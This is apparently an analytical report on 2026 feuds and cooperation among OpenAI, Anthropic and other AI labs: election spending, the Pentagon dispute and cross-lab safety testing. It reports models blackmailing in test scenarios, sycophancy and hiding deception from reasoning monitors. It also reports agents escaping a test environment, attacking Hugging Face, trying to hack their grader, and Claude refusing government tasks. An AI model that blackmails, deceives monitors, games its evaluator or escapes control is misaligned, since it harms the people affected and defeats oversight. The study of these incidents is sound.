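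The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law and was running for Congress in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, analysed the commission's records and found that the two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Bores. NDTV Profit's later figures are $15 million from Public First for him and $8 million from Leading the Future against him. Bores lost, and both networks then became cautious, putting only 5% of their direct spending into contested general election races. Sledge's sources attribute this caution to the public's growing dislike of AI.

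Anthropic says it gave its $40 million for public education and policy work, and Public First Action cannot use it to influence elections. The restriction may matter less than it seems, because money for education can free other donors' money for campaigns. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Public First Action had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. When it made its first gift, Anthropic (2026) also said the policies would not benefit it as a developer, because they would mean more scrutiny of companies like itself. That answers only part of Sacks's charge, because scrutiny can hurt a large company but hurt its smaller competitors more.

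Brockman has both financial and personal reasons for his giving. His stake in OpenAI is worth $30 billion, so $25 million would be a small price for rules that let the company release its models faster. He says that OpenAI's mission is "bigger than companies" and that he wants to support politicians who back AI despite its unpopularity, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI cofounder backs Trump with millions, arguing AI is bigger than politics*. OpenAI says the donations were personal.

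Hostility to Anthropic is a weaker explanation. Leading the Future existed before Public First, its biggest target had written a law affecting every frontier lab, and Andreessen, Horowitz and their firm gave it twice as much as the Brockmans did.

Personal hostility is easier to find on Amodei's side. The Brockmans also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC supporting Trump, and Hagey reported in Mint that Amodei called that donation "evil" in communication with colleagues. Amodei had refused to work with Brockman in 2020, so it's hard to tell how much he was objecting to Brockman rather than to the donation. Their history may have made him angrier, but he disagreed with the policies Leading the Future was promoting and would have had reason to fund its opponent even if strangers had paid for it.

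Brockman had pledged another $25 million to Leading the Future. Years of hostility from Amodei had not led him to back out, but he did so after the Bores race, under heavy pressure from OpenAI's employees. In a message quoted in Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'*, he told staff that the group had become "so much of a distraction for people here".

### The plans of July 2026 and OpenAI's September proposals

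Over five weeks in the summer of 2026, Hassabis, Altman and Amodei each published a plan for regulating frontier AI. Constantin (2026), in *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, found that they agreed on most of the main points:

- Independent outsiders should test frontier models before release.
- A single body should set standards, certify that companies meet them and restrict access to models it judges too dangerous.
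- The United States should lead, in preference to a patchwork of state laws or competing national rules.
- The rules should cover only the most powerful models, and the most urgent reasons for them are threats to national security such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

They differed over how much power the American government should have. Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block releases, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. The difference matters because an industry-led body might be slower to stop one of its own members, while a government agency could use its power for political ends. Sacks dismissed even the industry-led version. In August he called it a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and said the self-regulation was cover for a new government agency. He named both Amodei and Hassabis as its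 supporters.

OpenAI moved further toward supporting regulation on 9 September, when its policy chief, Chris Lehane, called for mandatory national safety regulation and endorsed four California bills. The bills covered independent risk assessments, standards for AI auditors, child safety and AI-enabled biological threats (Nair, 2026). Lehane had signed the 2025 letter warning Newsom about a patchwork of state rules. Anthropic had taken a similar position a year earlier, when it supported a state law but said it would prefer a federal one.

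Relations between the companies had not improved in the meantime. In March, during their dispute over a Pentagon contract, a Wall Street Journal column carried by Mint warned that the feud threatened to further rupture consensus on safety practices, and said it was hard to imagine Altman and Amodei lobbying together soon. Within four months the companies' plans overlapped, though they still published them separately. Altman was willing to support ideas closely associated with Amodei, who had accused him of dishonesty. That counts against the view that the feud determines each company's policy, but it doesn't show that the two men trust each other more, since distrust is itself a reason to want outside checks.

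Events outside the feud may also explain much of the movement. Nair links OpenAI's September endorsements to an incident in which its models escaped a testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Voters were also turning against the industry. In the NBC exit poll cited by NDTV Profit, two-thirds of them said AI would do society more harm than good. Companies that are likely to be regulated have an interest in helping to write the rules, whatever their leaders think of each other.

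The companies' published plans also leave them room to back out. While OpenAI's executives were calling for federal safety rules in October, Leading the Future was still spending Brockman's earlier donation on candidates who opposed restrictions, Reuters reported. The group's spokesman said it wanted a "strong, responsible national regulatory AI framework", which could describe almost any federal law. Senators from both parties have been negotiating a more specific bill, which would let the government block the release of models it considers unsafe and let companies challenge the decision in federal court. If OpenAI and Anthropic lobbied for the same version of that bill, each company would be supporting a power that the government could use to block that company's next model.

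## The Pentagon dispute of February and March 2026

The American government could put heavy pressure on an AI company without a new law. In early 2026 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted permission to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, and a day later President Trump ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's products. OpenAI had just said it wanted the same exceptions, so for about a day the two rivals seemed to be taking a joint stand.

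### From refusal to blacklisting

Anthropic had worked with the military since June 2024. In July 2025 it signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The contract ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic also banned "lethal" or "kinetic" uses, which would be a broader limit than the two exceptions it later defended.

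Defense officials said they had no plans for mass surveillance or for rushing autonomous weapons into use. Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) reports that they objected mainly to a private company dictating how the government could use AI. They also worried that Anthropic might question a use of Claude at a critical moment, which Anthropic denies.

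Amodei publicly refused the Pentagon's terms on Thursday 26 February. In his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he argued that the law has not caught up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life, so a promise to obey the law would still allow mass surveillance. His objection to autonomous weapons was more limited. He thought they might one day be critical to national defense, but that today's models were too unreliable to run them.

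The Pentagon had threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, which would keep its products out of defense contracts. It had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to remove its safeguards. Amodei called the threats contradictory, because one treated Claude as a security risk and the other as essential to national security.

That evening Altman wrote to OpenAI's staff that this was now "an issue for the whole industry" and that OpenAI had the same red lines. Employees of OpenAI and Google signed a letter the same day, urging their own executives to resist the Pentagon's pressure. But xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms, and Altman told his staff that he was looking for a deal too.

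The Pentagon gave Anthropic a deadline of 5:01 p.m. on Friday 27 February (Bond and Brumfiel, *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use*, 2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk minutes after Trump's order, according to The Washington Times (2026). He also told the Pentagon to bar its contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, and allowed six months for another company to take over Anthropic's work (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud*, 2026). Anthropic replied that the law covered only the use of Claude on defense contracts, and promised to sue (*Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, 2026).

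That afternoon, Altman told an OpenAI staff meeting that an agreement was emerging. OpenAI struck its deal for classified work within hours of Trump's order, according to Goldman's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (2026).

### The limits each company wanted

The next day OpenAI published part of its contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). It listed three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. On 2 March, after criticism from the public and its own employees, OpenAI announced stronger terms on surveillance.

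| | What Anthropic sought | OpenAI's published terms, 28 February | OpenAI's amendment, 2 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rule | All lawful uses, with two exceptions | All lawful purposes | No change announced |
| Surveillance | No mass domestic surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, consistent with existing law | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data; no use by the Pentagon's intelligence agencies without a new agreement |
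| Weapons | No fully autonomous weapons | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | No change announced |
| Technical limits | Usage policies as the main safeguard, according to OpenAI | Cloud only, with OpenAI's own filters and security-cleared staff | No change announced |

OpenAI's wording gave the Pentagon more room than Anthropic's exceptions would have. In *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* (Kahn, 2026), Charles Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI noted that the Pentagon can change its weapons policy whenever it wants. OpenAI maintains that the contract holds the Pentagon to the rules as they stand today. Bullock thought that was probably right for surveillance law, but he found nothing in the published wording that would do the same for weapons policy. Outsiders can't settle the question because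 OpenAI says government rules bar it from publishing the rest of the contract.

OpenAI relied more on technical safeguards to enforce its red lines. It argued that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself, which a cloud-only contract does not allow. Its filters would also block requests that crossed a red line. Katrina Mulligan, who runs its national security partnerships, said Anthropic had reduced or removed its models' usual safeguards for classified work and depended on usage policies, which "on their own, are not a guarantee of anything".

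Amodei told his staff that safeguards like OpenAI's were "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*. A model can't detect whether a person is supervising a weapon or whether the data it is analyzing came from Americans, and a user can give it false information. Both criticisms seem fair, because a usage policy does little if the supplier can't see how the customer uses the model, and false information can get past a filter.

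The amendment also suggests that the Pentagon had some room to compromise. By Amodei's account, near the end of the talks it offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about the "analysis of bulk acquired data". He refused because such analysis was the use that worried him most. A few days later the Pentagon agreed with OpenAI to prohibit deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with commercially acquired data.

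The word "deliberate" may explain the difference, since it could still let the government surveil Americans incidentally. Or the Pentagon may have been more willing to compromise with OpenAI than with Anthropic. Either way, the Pentagon improved its terms after only a weekend of public criticism, so it might have conceded more if both companies had refused to sign.

### Altman's account of his motives

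Altman said he had moved quickly to calm the conflict between the Pentagon and the industry. He admitted that the deal "was definitely rushed, and the optics don't look good", and later that it had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". OpenAI said it had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every lab and to try to resolve its dispute with Anthropic. Altman called the designation "a very bad decision" and said he hoped the Pentagon would reverse it. A trade association whose members include OpenAI wrote to the Pentagon to express concern.

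OpenAI risked fairly little by saying this once it had its contract. Refusing to sign until the Pentagon dropped the designation would have been a more credible signal, because OpenAI could have lost the deal or been blacklisted next.

Altman also had a reason to sign that had nothing to do with Amodei. In a post reported by Kahn, he wrote that the thought of AI companies acting as if they outranked the government terrified him, though he said mass domestic surveillance would terrify him too. Someone with that view might be reluctant to join a refusal even if his closest friend led it.

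OpenAI still faced a backlash over the deal. Some users campaigned to abandon ChatGPT, and Claude passed it to become the most downloaded free app in Apple's store. Leo Gao, who works on alignment at OpenAI, publicly called the contract's extra restrictions "window dressing". In the trust model, a pact is easier to sustain when defectors are penalized, and here customers and employees imposed a penalty without any formal agreement. It came too late to prevent the deal, but it probably helped produce the amendment.

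### Amodei's memo and apology

Amodei wrote to his staff within hours of Friday's announcements, apparently before OpenAI had published any of its contract. The Information published the 1,600-word memo on Wednesday 4 March. Amodei called OpenAI's messaging "mendacious" and, as Mint reported, wrote of "a pattern of behavior that I've seen often from Sam Altman". Altman's conflicting promises had angered him years earlier at OpenAI. He accused Altman of undercutting public support for Anthropic so that the government could punish the company more easily. He described OpenAI's employees as "sort of a gullible bunch", although many of them had just signed a letter supporting his position.

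Amodei's best evidence was that Altman claimed the same red lines on Thursday and accepted "all lawful purposes" on Friday. But Altman had told his staff on Thursday that he wanted a deal covering any use except those that were unlawful or unsuited to the cloud. That is close to what he signed, which makes it harder to say he deceived them. Altman also publicly criticized the designation, which doesn't fit a plan to help the government punish Anthropic, though he did so after Amodei wrote the memo.

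Amodei apologized on 5 March in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026). He regretted the memo's tone, said it did not reflect his "careful or considered views" and called it out of date, but he did not withdraw any particular claim about Altman.

The memo may have harmed Anthropic's relations with the government more than its relations with OpenAI. In it, Amodei wrote that Altman had given Trump "dictator-style praise" and that Anthropic had not. Citing unnamed people involved in the discussions, Albergotti (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Amodei grows up on the job* that the White House had been looking for a way to de-escalate, but that the memo spurred officials to carry out their threat. Amodei described recent talks as productive, but Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, wrote that there was no active negotiation, according to Fortune (2026).

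The Pentagon's formal letter reached Anthropic on the day the memo leaked, but Hegseth had called his decision final five days earlier. The leak may therefore have changed nothing. If it did end the chance of a compromise, the insult to Trump probably did more damage than anything Amodei wrote about Altman.

### Two designations, two courts

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts because the government had issued them under two different laws. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that one of the designations was invalid. She also found that it was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

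On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic could influence Claude through training and software updates, and cited cases where Claude had refused government tasks. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that Anthropic had since resolved those refusals and the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate its government model after deployment.

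Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. It argued that the majority had stretched a law meant for hostile foreign actors so far that it could apply to any government contractor, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. On 18 November the administration urged the full court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The second designation remains in force for now.

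If this ruling stands, it will make any future joint refusal riskier. A lab that refuses a government demand while its rivals accept could lose its status as a defense supplier as well as the contract in dispute. In the trust model, this lowers c, the value of cooperating when another lab defects, and so raises the trust threshold. The higher threshold would apply equally to labs whose leaders like each other.

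### Whether the feud divided them

Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, expected more state interference in frontier AI. In a post quoted by Mint, he wrote that it would be important for the industry to "hang tough together" until there were formal structures for such interference. He feared this was now less likely. His argument is plausible, because Amodei had accused Altman of bad faith in front of the whole industry. An executive who has seen a rival sign within hours of another company's punishment may also think that rival less likely to hold firm next time, even if he has never met its leader.

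The feud is harder to blame for what happened in February. That week, neither company publicly mentioned a proposal to refuse together, so Altman doesn't seem to have broken a promise to Anthropic. He may also have preferred to sign regardless of what Anthropic did. The State Department and other agencies soon began replacing Anthropic's technology with OpenAI's, which made it profitable for OpenAI to sign while Anthropic refused. If OpenAI valued that business more than a successful joint refusal, the two companies were in a prisoner's dilemma, and more trust would not have helped.

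The original contract's value was probably not decisive. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $19 billion at the time, so the full $200 million would have been about 1% of a year's revenue. The designation was a much larger threat because it could drive away other customers. Anthropic says its exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, though no court has confirmed this estimate.

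Google's behavior supports the view that the government could have divided any two competitors. Murgia reports that Google followed OpenAI in making a deal with the Pentagon. Google did so although its leaders had no comparable feud with Amodei and some of its employees had asked it to resist. It also had financial reasons to want Anthropic to do well, because it had invested in the company and sold Claude to its cloud customers.

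This is an imperfect test because OpenAI had already given the Pentagon an alternative to Claude. By then a refusal by Google would have changed little, whereas a refusal by both companies in February might have left the Pentagon with only Grok, which Axios reported was not seen as a full replacement. But xAI had already accepted the terms before the break, and Google signed after it, so OpenAI's decision looks fairly ordinary. The feud better explains the bitterness that followed.

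Personal hostility may have mattered more between Anthropic and the government. During the talks, Michael called Amodei a "liar" with a "God complex". One person briefed on the matter told Reuters that the dispute was "an ego and diplomacy problem". Lin's finding of retaliation suggests that the government was reacting to Anthropic's public criticism as well as its contract terms. A less outspoken company might have lost the contract without being blacklisted.

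In March, OpenAI announced that the Pentagon planned a working group with leaders from the frontier labs and cloud providers. The group could become one of the formal structures Ball wanted, and it might help the labs learn of the government's demands before they reach a deadline. But the labs would find it awkward to organize a refusal there with the Pentagon present. If they met without the Pentagon and agreed on terms of sale, they could face an antitrust complaint.

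## Joint safety work that continued during the feuds

Amodei's memo calling OpenAI's messaging "mendacious" leaked in March 2026. A month later, OpenAI and Anthropic were working with Google to stop Chinese companies from copying their models, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. Personal distrust did not prevent this work or several earlier projects. But companies can work together without relying much on each other, so how much trust these projects show depends on what each company risked.

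### Testing each other's models in 2025

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. All six models were already public, and the companies accessed them through the ordinary API. The only special arrangement was that both companies relaxed some external safety filters that would have interfered with the tests.

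Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) describe Anthropic's half in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. They had a version of Claude play users in thousands of invented conversations, and checked whether the models would help with crimes, flatter people or act to protect themselves. They found no model from either company "egregiously misaligned", meaning badly out of line with what its makers intended. Overall, o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 behaved worse, and often gave detailed help with clearly harmful requests when simply asked. Every model except o3 had some trouble with flattery. In a fictional scenario that gave the models a reason to blackmail someone, o3 did so in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%. Anthropic had altered the scenario for these two models, so their figures can't be compared with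 those for the others.

OpenAI (2025) found that Claude was very good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. Claude did less well than o3 and o4-mini against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules, but OpenAI blamed most of the gap on one test on errors in its automatic scoring. On factual questions without web search, Claude refused to answer up to 70% of the time, so it made few mistakes but was less useful, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more things up. OpenAI also ran each model 100 times through 13 simulated tasks designed to elicit deception, and found almost no difference between its models and Anthropic's.

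These reports are fairly good evidence of honest dealing. Anthropic said publicly that a competitor's model was often at least as safe as its own best ones, and OpenAI praised Claude where it did well. The companies also exchanged results before publishing, to reduce the chance of a serious misunderstanding. However, the criticism couldn't hurt OpenAI much, because it had launched GPT-5 by the time the reports came out and could say that the new model had improved on many of the faults.

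On 1 August, after the testing but before publication, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for allegedly breaking its terms. The two companies still published their reports together on 27 August, although most of the work was already finished when access was cut off and neither side had much left to risk.

Bowman and colleagues thank three people at OpenAI, including co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, for arranging the exercise. They also thank Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a group that evaluates AI models, for helping to arrange it. Altman and Amodei presumably knew about it, but they didn't have to negotiate with each other. Anthropic expected such exercises to remain a small part of its testing because they take a lot of organizing. It thought publishing its tests for anyone to use would often be more practical. Publishing them would also require no trust in OpenAI.

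### The second testing agreement

OpenAI and Anthropic came close to a second deal in 2026, as The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported in September. AzerNEWS's *OpenAI said to have been nearing AI deal with Anthropic* summarizes the terms, which came from one person with direct knowledge of the talks. Each company would get API access to the other's commercial models but not its unreleased ones, and neither would keep the other's data.

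Nobody seems to have confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic signed the cross-testing agreement or repeated the tests. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, described the agreement as legally binding and still under negotiation. Two days later, Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, wrote that the companies had reached the contract stage and then abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. His source was a podcast's summary of other reporting, so this is weak evidence that they abandoned it.

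Ehsan suggests two reasons why such a deal might fail. One is distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers to gain similar abilities cheaply. A company testing a rival's model could also use the answers it collects for training. The promise not to keep data was probably meant to prevent this, but it would be hard to check.

The other reason is legal liability. If OpenAI warned Anthropic in writing that a model was dangerous, and Anthropic released it anyway, people harmed by the model could use the warning in court. A company that refused to take part would have no such warning in its files.

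Any two competing labs would face both problems, but distrust could make the first one worse. Anthropic had already accused OpenAI of breaking its terms of use, so it might doubt a promise from OpenAI about data.

Musk proposed a much broader version on 14 September 2026. Swissinfo's *Elon Musk llama a los gigantes de la IA a probar mutuamente* reported that he wanted his own company, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and "three or four" leading Chinese companies to run their safety tests on one another's models. He argued that competitors would at least raise the alarm, whereas a company that tests only its own models is judging its own work. According to La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos*, the tests would happen before release, and Musk said his rivals had not accepted the idea.

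Testing before release would be more useful than the 2025 exercise, because a company could still fix or withhold the model. It would also be riskier, because competitors would learn what the company was about to launch. Musk was still suing OpenAI when he made the proposal, so he was apparently willing, at least in public, to let the company examine his models. He would have to give something up only if the others accepted.

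### The Frontier Model Forum

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 as an industry nonprofit for AI safety. Amazon and Meta have since joined. The Forum's executive director named these six companies as its members in testimony to a congressional subcommittee in June 2026, and Musk's company was not among them (Meserole, 2026).

His quarrels with OpenAI might explain his company's absence, but other quarrels have not kept companies out. OpenAI and Anthropic are both members, and so is Meta, whose technology chief called Altman dishonest during the fight over researchers.

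All the members signed an agreement on sharing information in March 2025, after about a year of work with their lawyers and technical experts. As Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* explains, it covers three kinds of information:

- weaknesses in a model, such as a new jailbreak or a way to corrupt its training data;
- threats from people trying to break into a model or manipulate it;
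- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or the ability to act autonomously.

Sharing is voluntary and restricted to members. The agreement gives a lab a way to warn its rivals about a dangerous capability, but its published terms don't require any lab to stop developing that capability.

In February 2026 the Forum reported that members had shared all three kinds of information, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. Its *Progress Update* doesn't count the warnings or give an example of a danger that one averted, so it is hard to tell whether members share the discoveries that matter most. The full agreement isn't public either, and a commenter complained in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* that outsiders therefore can't see whether or how it will be enforced.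 In a brief that May, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) called for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage responsible sharing.

The Forum plans to try sharing information with non-member labs. It could then include Musk's company without asking him to join an organization his opponents founded.

The Forum's best-documented use is against copying. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share information through it to detect distillation that violates their terms of service. OpenAI confirmed that it takes part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. Cybersecurity companies exchange details of attacks in a similar way. If OpenAI blocks someone for copying and they switch to Claude, a warning from OpenAI could help Anthropic recognize them sooner.

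This cooperation began soon after the Pentagon dispute, when relations between Altman and Amodei were at about their worst. But the companies were also protecting their profits. American officials have estimated that unauthorized distillation costs the country's labs billions of dollars a year, according to a person familiar with the findings. Preventing it also has a safety rationale, since a copier could leave out safeguards that stop a model from helping someone make a deadly pathogen. Rivals that distrust each other can still agree on a common enemy, but a slowdown would require them to give up profits instead of defending them.

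The cooperation has since grown. In September 2026, OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the company had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks, according to *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026). The three companies were reportedly also planning a standards body modelled on FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulatory body (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

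### Shared research and a shared examiner

Researchers at rival labs also write papers together, as those at OpenAI and DeepMind did in 2017. In the summer of 2025, researchers from several labs, including OpenAI and Anthropic, published a paper on monitoring the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. They argued that reading this text is an effective but fragile way to spot that a model may be planning to deceive someone.

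The joint tests that summer illustrate why reading a model's reasoning to detect deception may be a fragile method. OpenAI found that o3 was usually explicit in its reasoning when it planned to lie, which made the lies easier to catch. Opus 4 often seemed to avoid words associated with lying, even when it then deceived.

The companies' researchers could agree in a joint paper that models' raw reasoning was worth monitoring, but giving that reasoning to a rival was a bigger step. Their arrangement for testing each other's models still didn't include all of it, so Bowman and colleagues had to leave out the tests that needed access to private reasoning.

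The labs have been more willing to let the government test unreleased models. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to pre-release testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department. OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with the center since 2024 and renegotiated their agreements. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that the center had completed more than 40 assessments. Meta is not listed as a participant.

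xAI joined during the trial between Musk and Altman, while Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court. Neither dispute prevented the companies from using the same examiner. They did not have to show their unreleased models to each other, so they only had to trust the center to keep their secrets. However, the agreements are voluntary, and a competitor can't learn from a favourable assessment how fast the company is developing its next model.

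### Investments in competitors

Some of these companies also own part of their rivals. Google has invested in Anthropic and sells Claude to its cloud customers, although Claude competes with Google's own Gemini models. Microsoft has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Ehsan puts Microsoft's OpenAI stake at roughly 27%, worth about $135 billion, and reports that its Anthropic investment gained $3.2 billion in a single quarter.

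These investments give Google and Microsoft a reason to want the feuds to end, but apparently not enough power to end them. Microsoft's holdings did not stop OpenAI and Anthropic from accusing each other of misleading the public. If the second testing agreement did collapse, the holdings did not prevent that either.

An investor can also tolerate a good deal of rivalry. If a customer leaves Gemini for Claude, Google still earns something from cloud fees and its stake in Anthropic. Google would get no such compensation from a pact to slow both models.

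### What a cheat could have gained

Feuding companies may cooperate when little is at stake, or when both sides hand something over at the same time so that neither has to go first. Comparing what each arrangement put at risk gives some support to the first explanation.

| Cooperation | Who took part | What each side gave up | What a cheat could have gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint tests, 2025 | Mostly researchers | Staff time, some safety filters and control over the publicity | Answers to train on, or a chance to embarrass a rival |
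| Forum information-sharing | Technical experts and lawyers | Private knowledge of weaknesses and threats | Other members' warnings without giving any back |
| Paper on written reasoning | Researchers | Very little | Almost nothing |
| US government testing | Companies, under agreements with the center | Early access to unreleased models | Little from rivals, whose models it would not see |
| Nvidia's investment in Anthropic, 2025 | The companies, under a commercial deal | Up to $10 billion from Nvidia; a commitment to buy computing power from Anthropic | Money or computing power, until the other side noticed |

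In the trust model, low stakes mean that a company loses little if it cooperates and its rival cheats. In the earlier example, that loss was 4 and the threshold was 0.67. If the loss is only 0.5, the threshold falls to 0.5/(2 + 0.5), or 0.2, so a lab should take part even if it thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival will cheat. The joint tests and the paper plausibly had stakes this low, so they don't show that OpenAI and Anthropic trust each other enough for a slowdown.

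Simultaneous exchange could explain the joint tests, which both companies published on the same day, but not sharing through the Forum, where one lab may discover a jailbreak months before another has anything to offer in return. Members may share anyway because they expect to deal with each other again, and the others could stop warning a company that never shares.

Nvidia and Anthropic made their deal after Huang and Amodei had quarrelled publicly, so people on bad terms can cooperate even when a lot is at stake. But Nvidia mainly sells chips to the labs, so it had much less to lose from Anthropic's success than OpenAI would. Google's investment did help a direct competitor, but Google's leaders had no comparable feud with Amodei. None of these arrangements combines high stakes, direct competition and a personal feud, as a slowdown agreement between Altman and Amodei would.

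The failure of the second testing agreement suggests that low stakes and equal exchange may not be enough to secure cooperation. The agreement covered only commercial models, gave both companies the same access and followed a successful first attempt. The feud might have caused the failure, but the risks of copying and liability could also have stopped two friendly companies from signing. Those risks had probably grown since 2025, because a more capable model is more valuable to copy and ignoring a warning about it is more serious.

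## The pacing proposals of September to December 2026

On 12 September 2026 Amodei proposed that the frontier labs slow down together, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis all expressed support within hours. His competitors had never tried this kind of high-stakes agreement between direct rivals. The episode is the most direct test of whether the feuds prevent agreements, because the leaders had a proposal to consider and had publicly welcomed it. By early December two of the labs had slowed some of their own work, but nobody had signed a pact to slow down together.

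### The months before

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face unprompted and had tried to hack the system that graded their performance. He feared that in six to 12 months a more capable swarm that was just as badly aligned could take over the entire internet.

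Amodei wrote that it would be a mistake to dismiss the attack as one company's failure, and that Anthropic had had similar but less severe incidents. He had called OpenAI's messaging mendacious in March, and could easily have used the attack as proof that OpenAI was reckless.

In February Anthropic had loosened its pledge to halt or withhold models without adequate safeguards, and by June it was offering to slow down only if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* dismisses this as "a pledge that never has to be kept", because at least one rival would always refuse. Lawfare quotes a similar statement by a market-leading lab, which expected to slow down or pause if others near the frontier did so "in a verifiable manner". A lab in a trust dilemma would take this position, but so might a lab confident that its rivals would never agree.

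Pressure also came from employees. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he was resigning from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that he put the risk of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

### What each leader endorsed

Amodei proposed three steps, which the labs and governments need not take strictly in order:

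- Each frontier lab gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access to its work, much like an employee's.
- Frontier labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
- The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

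He used "pacing" to mean that companies should take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and that outsiders should confirm they had. He did not mean halting training. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when Musk signed a letter asking for one, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them.

Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators regardless of what its rivals did. Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would admit evaluators too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. He made no promise about limiting progress.

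Musk posted "Dario is right". He later added that research itself was unlikely to slow, but that companies could choose not to release new capabilities to the public. This is a much weaker idea than Amodei's, because a lab can still use a model it withholds from customers to build the next one. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also did not need a public release to do so.

Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* lists Hassabis among the supporters. In Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026), the antitrust lawyer says that Altman, Musk and Hassabis "endorsed variations within hours". That is accurate, but according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, neither Altman's reply nor Musk's fully endorsed the plan.

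To turn their stated agreement into a pact, the leaders would have had to settle what to limit, how to measure it, who would check and what would happen to a lab that broke the limit. Altman had hinted that talks about this were under way. The day before Amodei's essay appeared, Fortune's editor asked him why he didn't get into a room with Amodei, Musk and Hassabis to make a plan. Altman answered, "I think that will happen", but refused to "pre-announce private discussions" (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*).

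OpenAI and Anthropic were quarrelling that same month over credit for the Navier-Stokes result. Altman still adopted Amodei's idea of evaluators within hours, although he had an obvious reason to be seen doing something after his company lost control of its agents.

### Antitrust law and the waiver

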